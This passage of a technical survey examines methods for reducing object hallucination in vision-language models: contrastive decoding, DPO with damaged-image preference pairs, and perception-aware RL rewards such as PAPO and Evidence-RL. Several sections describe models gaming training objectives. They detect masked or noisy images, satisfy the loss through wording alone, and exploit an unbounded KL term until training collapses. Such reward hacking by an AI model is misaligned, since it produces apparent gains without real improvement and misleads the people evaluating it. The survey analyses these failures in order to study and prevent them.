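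The cutoff's share of the gain depends on the questions. On photographs from another collection, GQA, contrastive decoding improved on plain sampling by 2.8 points when the absent objects were random, and the cutoff alone gained 1.6. For common absent objects and for those associated with the scene, the cutoff alone came within 0.1 points of the full method. Leng and colleagues' own tests also show a large effect from the cutoff. On the perception tasks of the MME benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 scored about 1,279 with ordinary sampling, 1,299 with the contrast but no cutoff, and 1,474 with the contrast and a strict cutoff of 0.5.

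One result does not fit the "Yes" explanation. For InstructBLIP, another model, precision on the questions with random absent objects rose from 81.67% to 88.55% while recall barely changed, so the model rejected more absent objects without missing more real ones. But the baseline sampled its answers, so the cutoff may have produced this gain too.

### Replacing the contrast with a constant or with noise

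These results leave open whether the contrast contains a useful signal that the "Yes" bias hides. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for one directly in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They gave 9,000 POPE questions to LLaVA-1.5 and collected its "Yes" answers. The object was absent in 257 of these cases and present in 3,453. For each question, they measured how far the contrast moved the balance between "Yes" and "No". A useful correction would push the hallucinated answers towards "No" and leave the others unchanged.

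Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "Yes". The average shift in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) was 3.32 for hallucinated answers and 3.60 for correct ones. Bendre and colleagues found that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer receives less support from the contrast than a randomly chosen correct one 52.3% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

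The finding of no information strictly applies only to visual contrastive decoding. The same figure was 63.9% for instruction contrastive decoding and 69.1% for SID. But SID still pushed hallucinated answers towards "Yes" on average, though less strongly, and the shifts from instruction contrastive decoding were too small to change many answers. For all three methods, whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 3% of the variation in the shift.

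The model had the information needed for a good correction. A simple classifier trained on its internal activations at the eighth layer or later could detect whether the object was present. Much of that information also survived in the damaged run, so subtracting one run from the other largely canceled it.

A null result could also come from an insensitive test, so Bendre and colleagues ran theirs on an artificial shift designed to be selective, which scored 88.5%. For visual contrastive decoding, the test could have detected a selective component as small as 0.15 log-odds, about 1/24 of the method's average shift.

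They then replaced the contrast with a constant, adding 0.84 to the log-odds of "Yes" on every question. This gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% for visual contrastive decoding. They chose 0.84 because it gave the best accuracy on the same questions, which inflates its accuracy. A fairer comparison uses the average shift from visual contrastive decoding as the constant, and this gave 86.48%. Any information about the image would have to be in how the shift varies between questions, and that variation lowered accuracy.

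For captions, they compared the methods with greedy decoding and with random numbers with the same average and spread as the contrast. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Decoding | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4% |
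| Random numbers in place of the contrast, with the cutoff | 51.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

Greedy decoding also performed best on two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. The analysis of internal layers covers only LLaVA-1.5 on yes-or-no questions. The negative results had one partial exception. Among the most likely candidate words in LLaVA-1.5's captions, SID raised the scores of 58.7% of the real objects and lowered those of 61.2% of the hallucinated ones, as its designers intended.

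### Comparing a real object with a hallucinated one

Yes-or-no questions make it hard to separate better perception from a readiness to say "Yes". *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking which of five objects is visible in a photograph. The four absent objects are one that often accompanies a visible object, one that suits the whole scene, one that doesn't suit it, and one chosen at random. The benchmark has 2,000 photographs and presents the options in five orders. It reads the logits at the first token of the answer, before any cutoff is applied.

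For each photograph, the researchers take the contrast for the real object $g$ and subtract the average contrast for the hallucinated objects $H$:

$$\text{CGM} = \Delta_g - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \Delta_h.$$

This contrastive grounding margin is positive when the contrast favors the real object. Here $\Delta$ is a difference in logits, and a push that raises every option equally cancels out. The results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 were:

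| Decoding | Accuracy, $\alpha = 1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 3$ | Positive margins | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 71.1% | 71.1% | – | – |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 69.2% | 63.3% | 41.6% | −0.03 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 77.5% | 83.2% | 93.6% | 0.39 |
| SID | 81.5% | 77.2% | 74.7% | 1.28 |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 87.2% | 98.3% | 3.25 |

Chen and colleagues tested four models on questions with one correct option and on questions with several. Visual contrastive decoding did not raise accuracy in any of these eight settings, whereas SID and AvisC raised it in all of them. This result is the best evidence for the general approach, and it suggests that the choice of what to damage matters more than the subtraction. The instruction method was less dependable, and it lowered accuracy on the larger InstructBLIP model from 21.8% to 12.8%.

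These gains may overstate how much the better variants use the image. The baseline in *CONCOR* samples its answers, and there is no greedy baseline. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula doubles the clean-image logits, so if the damaged run's logits are nearly uniform, the result is close to sampling from a sharper version of the original distribution. Sharpening alone would remove many random errors and make the margin positive wherever the model already scored the real object above the others.

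A good margin on single answers doesn't guarantee better descriptions either. AvisC had the best margins, but on AMBER, a benchmark of longer descriptions, its hallucination rate was 48.0%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary sampling and 39.0% for SID. Chen and colleagues trace part of this to the text already generated with AvisC. When they gave the ordinary model the opening of an AvisC description to continue, the model's hallucination rate rose from 21.3% to 23.3%.

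### What happens when the contrast becomes training data

During decoding, a flawed contrast affects one answer at a time, and a user can switch it off. Training makes its effects part of the model. The connection with DPO is especially close. Before the cutoff, visual contrastive decoding gives each token a probability proportional to

$$p(y \mid v, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid v, x)}{p(y \mid v', x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

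For a one-token answer, this distribution is the DPO solution that Pan and colleagues derived for the case where the chosen responses come from the clean image, the rejected ones come from the noisy image, and the reference is the model with the clean image. The strength $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\beta$, so a common DPO setting of $\beta = 0.1$ gives $\alpha = 10$, ten times the strength that Leng and colleagues used. DPO also has no plausibility cutoff. Real training usually stops well before reaching this solution, but it moves toward it, so if noise makes a model say "No", these pairs train it to say "Yes".

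Imitating contrastively decoded answers carries over the same flaw more directly. Suppose a researcher uses LLaVA-1.5 to label 10,000 yes-or-no questions, half of them about absent objects. At the error rates implied by Leng and colleagues' greedy decoding results, ordinary decoding would produce about 100 false "Yes" labels and contrastive decoding about 380. The contrastive labels would still be more accurate overall, because they would miss about 410 fewer real objects. A researcher who compared only average accuracy would therefore choose the dataset that teaches more hallucination.

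Favero and colleagues did train on contrastively decoded text. They had LLaVA write 10,000 preference pairs about its own images, without human labels. M3ID produced the chosen caption, and the model without the image produced the rejected one. Captions written without an image usually had little in common with the real ones, which made the comparison too easy to be useful, so the researchers started both captions from the first sentence of one written with the image. They then trained the model with DPO for five epochs.

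The training slightly improved on M3ID's captions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share with a hallucinated object fell from 13.8% to 13.5%, and the share of real objects mentioned rose from 55.1% to 55.8%. The effect was larger on POPE, although the model had trained only on captions. This model had the opposite bias from the one Yin and colleagues studied, since it answered "Yes" to 84.0% of the questions. The accuracy and "Yes" rates that Favero and colleagues report imply the following:

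| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary decoding | 64.9% | 99% | 69% |
| With M3ID | 70.3% | 93% | 53% |
| With M3ID and DPO | 74.4% | 94% | 45% |

M3ID's own gain could be a simple shift towards "No", since the model recognized fewer real objects as well as inventing fewer. Training then reduced false "Yes" answers by another eight points while slightly increasing correct "Yes" answers. A shift towards "No" can't explain both changes, so the trained model became better at telling present objects from absent ones.

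It isn't clear that contrastive decoding caused the improvement. The model had access to the image when it generated the chosen captions but not the rejected ones, and M3ID also altered the word choices in the chosen captions. The main experiments do not include a model trained with the same rejected captions but with ordinary captions as the chosen responses. If such a model did equally well, access to the image would explain the improvement, and M3ID would add only side effects, such as a tendency to leave out the man holding the leash.

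## Preference pairs built from damaged images

Damaged images can be used in preference training in two ways. In the first, the model answers a question about the damaged image, and that answer is the rejected response in a pair with a better one. In the second, the response stays the same, and the model is trained to give it a higher probability with the intact image than with the damaged one. Pairs of responses are easy to make, but a model can often tell the two responses apart without using the image. Pairs of images remove that shortcut, but the model can still take another by detecting the damage.

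### Rejected responses from a noisy or missing image

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced POVID, which trains LLaVA-1.5 to prefer 17,000 answers from its instruction data over two kinds of worse answer. GPT-4V writes one kind by adding plausible errors to the preferred answer, such as a wrong color or an object that often appears with the visible ones. LLaVA-1.5 generates the other kind during training from a noisy copy of the image.

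The amount of noise affects which words the model favors. In one example, the model sees a picture of a knife and a plate and has to continue a sentence that mentions the knife. With some noise, "fork" becomes more likely than "plate", presumably because knives and forks often appear together in the training data. With more noise, the most likely word is "pixel", which describes the noise. Zhou and colleagues therefore limit the noise so that a person can still recognize the picture.

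To produce the noisy answer, the model picks the most likely next word at each position, given the preferred answer's words up to that point. Most of its choices match the preferred answer, so the two answers differ mainly where the noise changed a prediction. This helps isolate the effect of the noise, but the resulting text may be broken. If the preferred answer contains "an apple", the noisy run might choose "a" and then still choose "apple", because it receives "an" from the preferred answer instead of its own "a". The result is "a apple", which a model can reject for its grammar without any image.

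The loss also departs from standard DPO. With $m$ for the image, $m'$ for the noisy copy, $y_t$ for GPT-4V's answer and $y_n$ for the noisy one, it has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{POVID} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h(y_w \mid m) - h(y_t \mid m) - h(y_n \mid m')\big)\big],$$

where each reward has its own coefficient in place of $\beta$. The last term measures the noisy answer's probability given the noisy image. A model can therefore lower the loss by changing how it responds to noise, without improving on clean images.

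The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5. MMHalBench is a set of 96 questions with answers scored from zero to six.

| Rejected answers | Captions with a hallucinated object | POPE | MMHalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.8% | 85.90 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4V's errors | 39.6% | 86.04 | 2.65 |
| Noisy-image answers | 50.4% | 85.19 | 2.54 |
| Both | 31.8% | 86.90 | 2.69 |

Preference pairs that used answers generated from noisy images reduced hallucination in captions, but less than pairs that used GPT-4V's errors. Used alone, the noisy-image pairs also slightly lowered the POPE score. Yin and colleagues found that noise makes LLaVA-1.5 overlook objects instead of inventing them, which may explain part of the difference.

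APASI, from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, withholds the image and controls more closely what the model writes without it:

1. The model describes an image, and this description becomes the preferred response.
2. A program selects about a fifth of the sentences, favoring later ones because hallucinations are more common there.
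3. For each selected sentence, it picks an object that often appears with the described objects but that the description doesn't mention.
4. The model, now without the image, completes a stock opening such as "There is a", followed by the object's name. The new sentence replaces the selected one.

Training with 23,000 images reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing a hallucinated object from 51.0% to 38.1%, and training with 130,000 reduced it to 23.2%. Results on yes-or-no questions were mixed. With the larger dataset, the F1 score rose from 74.7 to 86.7 on the AMBER benchmark but fell from 85.9 to 85.0 on POPE. When the POPE prompt asked for a description before the answer, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original (87.4 against 86.9).

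Without the stock openings, the hallucination rate rose to 66.7%, well above that of the untrained model. Lu and colleagues explain that a model without an image may not reliably write anything false, so in many pairs the rejected response is no longer worse. But the openings also mark the rejected sentences, so a model can lower the loss by avoiding the phrase "can also be seen", without checking for any object. Some injected sentences may also be true, because the program compares the new object with the description and not with the picture.

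Withholding the image changed the trained model's next-word probabilities more than it changed the original model's, which suggests that the training affected more than phrasing. The trained model was more sensitive to the image, though not necessarily more accurate about what it showed.

### How a text-only preference satisfies the loss

The DPO loss shows why such leaks matter. Let $q$ be the question, and suppose training changes the reference model only by multiplying each response's probability by a factor that depends on the question and the wording:

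$$\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y \mid m, q)\, e^{g(q, y)/\beta}}{Z(m, q)}.$$

The divisor $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The implicit reward is then $g(q, y) - \beta \log Z(m, q)$. The chosen and rejected responses share the same image and question, so $Z$ cancels:

$$h(y_w) - h(y_l) = g(q, y_w) - g(q, y_l).$$

The image does not appear on the right-hand side. If wording alone separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, the loss can approach zero while the model learns nothing about images. The model still uses the image through the reference model's probabilities, but no better than it did before training.

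Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, express the problem by splitting the model's preference into a text part and an image part:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)} + \big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the ablation contrast with the whole image removed. DPO rewards growth in the sum, whether it comes from the text part or the image part. Suppose the text part starts at −2 and the image part at 1. If training raises the text part to 2 and the image part stays at 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02 with $\beta = 1$.

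In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO needs the images. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, though the one trained without images may have done slightly better. The pairs came from an existing collection of responses by 12 models, so the shortcut of learning without the images is not limited to ablation data.

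The control shows that most of DPO's gain did not require images, but it could have missed a modest benefit from them. DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, on a benchmark of 96 questions. However, plain DPO did not improve steadily as the number of pairs grew.

### When the rejected response is a correct refusal

A model given a blank image may describe it as blank. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine open vision-language models 1,000 questions each and replaced the photographs with black images or noise. The table shows how often five of the models invented an answer instead of refusing.

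| Model | Answered on black images | Answered on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% |

Hong and Quan trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish black images from real ones using each layer's activations at the last text token. For every model, the probe at the best layer was at least 99% accurate, and noise images were equally easy to separate from real ones. When the researchers assigned random labels to activations from real images, the probes stayed near chance. The activations therefore contained information about whether the image was missing, even when the model made up an answer, but the probes cannot show whether that information influenced the answer.

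Hong and Quan then used DPO to try to stop Qwen2.5-VL-7B from inventing answers. They built 3,087 preference pairs, with the model's response to the full image as chosen and its response to the black image as rejected. After three epochs, accuracy on ordinary images had fallen only from 72.1% to 71.1%, but the model answered on 99.7% of black images, up from 45.8%.

Hong and Quan later found a flaw in the pairs. They had meant to select cases in which the model detected the black image but invented an answer anyway. Their rule compared the model's own response with stock refusals such as "The image is completely black" and classed the response as invented if it was more likely per token. But a model's own most likely response is nearly always more likely than a sentence written by someone else, even when both are refusals. Across the nine models, the rule flagged 6,827 of 6,828 candidate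 cases as invented, although 4,299 of the flagged responses were refusals. Hong and Quan corrected their classification of the models but did not repeat the training.

The training may therefore have penalized correct refusals. This is an inference from the evaluation questions, where the rule flagged 72.4% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses. Flagged refusals made up 46.9% of all responses. If the training data had the same mix, about 2,000 of the 3,087 rejected responses would have been refusals. The true number could differ, since the rule selected a smaller share of the training pool, about 61%.

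Standard DPO scores both responses in a pair with the full image. A refusal claiming that the image is black is therefore false, and penalizing it is correct. But wording alone distinguishes a refusal from an answer, so the model can lower the loss by making refusals unlikely for every image, including black ones.

Two other measurements fit this explanation. On black images, the gap in log-probability per token between the model's own response and the best stock refusal grew from 1.42 to 4.00, a change so large that refusals almost certainly became less likely even there. The advantage that stock refusals gained from a black image over a real one also grew, from 3.85 to 9.04, so their probability must have fallen even further on real images. Training that rejected refusals on real images would have both effects.

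Hong and Quan propose that the model memorized the preferred text without relying more on the image, which is compatible with this explanation. Retraining on only the pairs with invented answers would help distinguish the two. Both responses in those pairs commit to an answer, so training would not directly discourage refusing.

A second attempt failed in the opposite way. Hong and Quan trained the same model to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning over its hallucinated answers. Accuracy on complex questions rose by 24 points, but accuracy on questions about whether an object was present fell from 85.4% to 46.3% because the model became cautious about all such questions.

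The risk of penalizing refusals is greater with newer models. Qwen3-VL-8B answered for only 4.7% of the black images, so nearly all of its blank-image responses would be refusals. Anyone who builds pairs this way has to read the rejected responses, or at least filter out those that correctly report a missing image.

### Keeping the response and changing the image

To make the image matter, Wang and colleagues added a second kind of comparison to DPO. It uses only the chosen response $y_w$ and contrasts the intact image $m_w$ with a damaged one, $m_l$:

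$$\mathcal{L}_{image} = -\log\sigma\big(h(m_w, q, y_w) - h(m_l, q, y_w)\big).$$

Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the contrast between the two images in the model being trained, and $\Delta_{ref}$ for the same contrast in the reference model. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{image} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_{ref}(y_w)]\big).$$

This image preference trains the ablation contrast directly, because the response's text-only log-probability is the same for the intact and damaged images and cancels. If a model ignored images, $\Delta_\theta$ would be zero, and the loss would be higher than at the start of training whenever the reference model favored the intact image.

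A text-only change can still have an indirect effect because probabilities must sum to one. Making refusals more likely on all images reduces the probability of $y_w$ more on damaged images, where refusals were already common, than on intact ones. This effect is limited, and it at least encourages sensible behavior on damaged images.

The more serious shortcut is to detect the damage. In the six-wheeled car example, the model gives "six" a probability of 0.15 with the photograph and 0.01 with a blank image. Training could reduce the blank-image probability to 0.001 and leave the other unchanged. With $\beta = 1$, the loss would fall from 0.69 to about 0.10, yet the model would still tell the user that the car has four wheels. A model can lower the loss on every pair by recognizing black, noisy or patched images and making all ordinary responses to them unlikely. Hong and Quan's probes suggest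 that the model already contains the information it needs to recognize them.

Wang and colleagues combine the image preference with standard DPO and a third term, which they call an anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{anchor} = -\log\sigma\big(h(m_w, q, y_w) - \delta\big).$$

With $\delta = 0$, this term discourages the model from making the chosen response less likely than it was before training. It rules out solutions in which the response's probability falls with both images but falls further with the damaged one. The model can still rely on damage detection, favoring the response on every clean image and suppressing it on every damaged one.

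The full method, mDPO, reduced hallucination in Bunny far more than DPO did on Object HalBench, which measures the share of image descriptions that mention an absent object.

| Training | MMHalBench score | Hallucination on Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO and image preference | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| All three | 2.96 | 27.0% |

The image preference contributed more than the anchor, but each worked much better with the other. The largest gain was on MMHalBench questions that contain a false premise about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. A model has to use the image to detect a false premise, so this is good evidence of better image use. But each category has only about a dozen questions, and a model that had become more likely to dispute any question would also score higher.

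### Fewer errors, and often fewer objects

Hallucination also falls when a model describes less. The AMBER benchmark helps check for this because it measures both the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination and the share of real objects that the descriptions mention. The table combines results for mDPO, PEA-DPO and two other methods that use image preferences, which come from *CHiP* and *MCM-DPO* (both by Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025).

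| Model and training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Bunny, DPO | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny, mDPO | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no preference training | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, PEA-DPO | 10.3% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, DPO | 38.9% | 61.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, CHiP | 24.5% | 57.8% |
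| LLaVA-1.6-7B, MCM-DPO | 27.9% | 61.2% |

In all but one comparison, the model with the image preference mentioned fewer real objects than the other model. Hallucination fell proportionally much more. For Bunny, mDPO reduced hallucination by 36% and coverage of real objects by 9%. Caution could still explain much of the fall in hallucination, because a model that leaves out its least certain statements loses more false objects than real ones. Feng and colleagues attribute their method's lower coverage to a more conservative strategy.

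MCM-DPO is the exception because it reduced hallucination by 11 points compared with DPO without lowering coverage, which caution alone cannot explain. But it adds several losses to DPO at once, so the result can't be attributed to the image preference alone.

### Which damaged image to reject

If the damaged image is too similar to the original, the response may describe it just as well, and the preference is unjustified. If the image is too different, the model can easily reject it. Four of the studies compared several kinds of damage. Each column below uses a different benchmark, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. Lower is better except for MCM-DPO, where the number measures word overlap with human-written image descriptions.

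| Rejected image | mDPO, Object HalBench | CHiP, Object HalBench | MCM-DPO, ROUGE-L | PEA-DPO, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion noise | – | 4.9% | 39.54 | – |
| Crop | 27.0% or 33.7% | 5.8% | 39.15 | 11.3% |
| Rotation | – | 7.8% | 37.23 | 12.5% |
| Black image | – | 9.4% | 39.41 | 12.3% |
| Unrelated photograph | 40.7% | 10.9% | 37.63 | – |
| Random blocks over 30% | – | – | – | 14.1% |
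| Targeted mask over 9% | – | – | – | 10.3% |

Unrelated photographs did badly in all three studies that tried them. Wang and colleagues consider such images too easy to identify. A model can learn to notice, without examining any detail, that a photograph of a beach does not match a description of a kitchen.

Fu and colleagues conclude from the CHiP results that rejected images should resemble the originals. Hallucination was lowest with 500 steps of noise and increased with either less or more. They suggest that light noise leaves the two images too similar for a clear preference, whereas heavy noise makes them too easy to tell apart. Without any image preference, CHiP's hallucination rate was 9.2%, so black images (9.4%) and unrelated photographs (10.9%) gave no benefit on this measure.

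The evidence from MCM-DPO is less clear. This method trains a model to write alt text, the short image descriptions that blind people use online, from an image and the post around it. Fu and colleagues again conclude that greater similarity generally helps. But a black image, which preserves nothing, scored 39.41, nearly as high as the best noise setting and higher than the milder settings of 300 and 500 steps, which scored 37.00 and 37.53.

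Some of MCM-DPO's comparisons change the image, the post and the response all at once, so a model can satisfy them by using any one of the three. Yet removing the term that changes all three lowered the score from 39.54 to 33.60, a larger drop than removing either of the other groups of terms caused. Comparisons that change several things at once can evidently improve a benchmark score, but the improvement does not show which input the model learned to use.

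Feng and colleagues argue for removing the most important content. They make 30 versions of an image, each with a random 9% masked, and keep the one least similar to the original, as measured by the image-text model CLIP. These masks gave the best results in their comparison, ahead of random blocks that covered more than three times as much of the image.

CLIP similarity is an imperfect guide to which parts of an image matter to the response. A mask may lower the similarity by covering a prominent object that the response never mentions, or by looking strange, like the black squares that led ResNet-50 to classify images as crosswords and mazes.

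The loss that Feng and colleagues used also seems to reward detecting the damage. It drops the reference model and sets a target of 4.5 for the difference in average log-probability per token between the intact and masked images. To meet that target, a typical token must be about 90 times as likely with the intact image. Yet most words in a description should be nearly as likely when 9% of the picture is missing. A model that reads both images properly would fall far short of the target, whereas a model that detects the mask could reach it by making the whole response less likely. The term's low weight, 0.2, limits this incentive.

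*AdaViP* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ties the removal more closely to the response. One program lists the objects in a picture, a second locates them, a third traces their outlines, and a fourth erases each object in turn and fills the gap with plausible background. The rejected image is the version with the lowest CLIP similarity to the preferred response. In one example, this removes a frisbee, so the response contains a statement that the new picture contradicts. There is no patch to reveal the edit, although the filled area may contain subtler traces.

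AdaViP also reports that models learned to reject altered images faster than they learned to reject worse responses, so the image comparisons dominated training. Its loss therefore gives more weight to whichever rejected example the model currently rates as more plausible. The full method reduced the share of responses with a hallucination on Object HalBench by 93.7%. Models may have learned the image comparisons quickly by using a shortcut, but comparing what the images show may also be easier than choosing between two subtly different texts.

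The two recommendations may be compatible. PEA-DPO's masked image is 91% intact, and AdaViP's differs from the original by one object. Both images are close to the original but lack something decisive. The same idea can explain why moderate noise works well, since it removes detail but preserves the general scene. It also explains the poor results for rotation. A rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the training penalizes a correct description.

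The rejected image's closeness to the original does not explain every result. Black images nearly matched the best noise setting for MCM-DPO. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, they also had the second-best MMHalBench score, 2.90, behind targeted masks at 3.03 and ahead of crops at 2.69. The mDPO result is ambiguous. Its best crop involves less than 20% of the image, but it is unclear whether the crop removes that part, which would leave the rejected image close to the original, or keeps only that part, which would leave it far from the original.

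None of these comparisons isolates the effect of masking content that the response mentions. Feng and colleagues' random blocks differ from their targeted masks in area as well as placement. A direct test would use masks of the same size and shape, some over content that the response mentions and some over background. If the idea is right, training with masks over the mentioned content should produce a better model.

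The same masks could also reduce the damage shortcut if training compared two patched photographs instead of a clean one and a patched one, as in the earlier example of the wheels and the background. Re-Align, a 2025 method, retrieves similar real photographs to use as the rejected images, which have no trace of removal. But these photographs may differ from the original in many irrelevant ways, and the response may still be true of them.

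## Reinforcement learning rewards from hidden image evidence

Suppose a model makes four attempts to say how many wheels an ordinary car has. It counts them correctly in two rollouts, guesses "four" from habit in the third, and miscounts in the fourth. A correctness reward gives the first three rollouts 1 and the last 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of about 0.58 and −1.73. The guess gets the same advantage as the correct counts, so training reinforces both.

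*Evidence-RL* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If two models give the same answers on the training data but only one relies on the image, no reward computed from the images, questions and answers can favor the one that does. This requires the models to agree on every training example. A single photograph of a six-wheeled car would separate them, because the model that guesses would get it wrong. A correctness reward fails to distinguish them only where the language prior gives the right answer.

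In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 273,000 image questions with rewards for correctness and format. The model learned to write short, uninformative reasoning, which was enough for easy questions but failed on harder ones. In response, they had the model describe the image first, and rewarded descriptions that let its language component answer the question without the image.

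### PAPO

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, rewards the model for making different predictions when part of the image is missing. For each image $v$, they mask a random 60% or so of the patches to make $v'$, and then maximize

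$$\mathcal{J}_{PAPO} = \mathcal{J}_{GRPO} + \gamma\, D_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid v, q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid v', q)\big] - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{mask}].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it equals the average of the ablation contrast $\Delta(y)$ over the model's own responses to the full image. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. The last two terms penalize high entropy with the full and masked images.

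A model can increase PAPO's divergence term just by making its responses less likely with the masked image, the same shortcut that DPO on damaged images allows. The DPO loss flattens as the contrast grows, but the divergence has no upper limit, so PAPO's incentive to increase it continues. The term applies to wrong responses as well as right ones.

Wang and colleagues observed models exploiting this term. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, raising $\gamma$ from 0.005 to 0.02 improved the average score from 48.6 to 49.9, but at 0.04 training collapsed and the score fell to 34.4. Training of the 7-billion-parameter version already collapsed at 0.02, and the model began inserting unrelated words into its reasoning. During the collapse, entropy rose with both the full and the masked image, which suggested penalizing both.

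At $\gamma = 0.02$, penalizing entropy on the full image alone prevented the 7-billion-parameter model's collapse, while penalizing it on the masked image alone only delayed the collapse. Penalizing it on both images gave the best score, but at $\gamma = 0.04$ training failed even with both penalties. The penalties also don't prevent the masking shortcut, because a model can confidently answer when it sees the full image and confidently refuse when it sees black patches.

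The table gives average accuracy on the nine test sets that Wang and colleagues used. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that skips questions where all rollouts are right or all are wrong.

| Model | Training method | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
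| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 |

The largest relative gain the paper reports, 17.5%, is over a baseline that collapsed late in training and finished below plain GRPO. The others are between 4.4% and 5.5%, and counting questions contributed heavily to some of them. With GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, counting accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, which accounts for about 60% of the average improvement. Perception errors fell by 30.5% in a manual comparison.

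Masking 60% to 80% of the patches worked best. A fully black image gave an average of 48.5, barely above GRPO's 47.9, and made collapse more likely. Random masks also did better than masks over the most prominent objects. Wang and colleagues suggest that hiding whole objects teaches the model to attend to every object instead of the informative ones.

### Evidence-RL's matched regions

PAPO's masks show that the image mattered to a response, but not which part of it mattered. *Evidence-RL* hides one region at a time. Each training question comes with a box around an object that is likely to be relevant, taken from COCO's labels. The method selects three other boxes of the same area elsewhere in the picture. To hide a region $\Omega$, it replaces the region's tokens inside the model with the average of the neighboring tokens. It then measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls:

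$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid v, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid v_{\setminus\Omega}, q).$$

The evidence margin compares the relevant region's drop, $s(\Omega^{ev})$, with the drops from the three control regions:

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega^{ev}) - \text{mean}(s^{non})}{\text{std}(s^{non}) + \epsilon}\right).$$

The function $\tanh$ keeps the margin between −1 and 1, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the model reacts only to something being missing, all four regions should cause similar drops and the margin should be near zero. PAPO does not control for this reaction.

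The reward combines the margin with a correctness score, $R_{ans}$:

$$R = R_{ans}\, g(m) + 0.1\,m, \qquad g(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right).$$

The paper illustrates this with a car that has one visible front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare. Two rollouts both answer "4". One assumes that a sedan has two wheels at the front and two at the back, and the other counts the wheels in the picture. Their values of $g$ are 0.18 and 1.00, and their rewards are 0.11 and 0.78. If both have the same correctness score, these figures imply a score of about 0.7 and margins of about −0.15 and 0.85:

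- The assumed answer earns $0.7 \times 0.18 - 0.1 \times 0.15 \approx 0.11$.
- The counted answer earns $0.7 \times 1.00 + 0.1 \times 0.85 \approx 0.78$.

A correctness reward would have given the two rollouts the same reward. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the sevenfold gap matters less than it seems. If these were the only two rollouts, any gap would give them advantages of 1 and −1.

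*Evidence-RL* says that correctness still dominates the reward, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A correct answer with a margin of −0.5 earns about −0.05, because $g$ is almost zero. A wrong answer with a margin of 0.5 earns 0.05, so training would favor it over the correct one.

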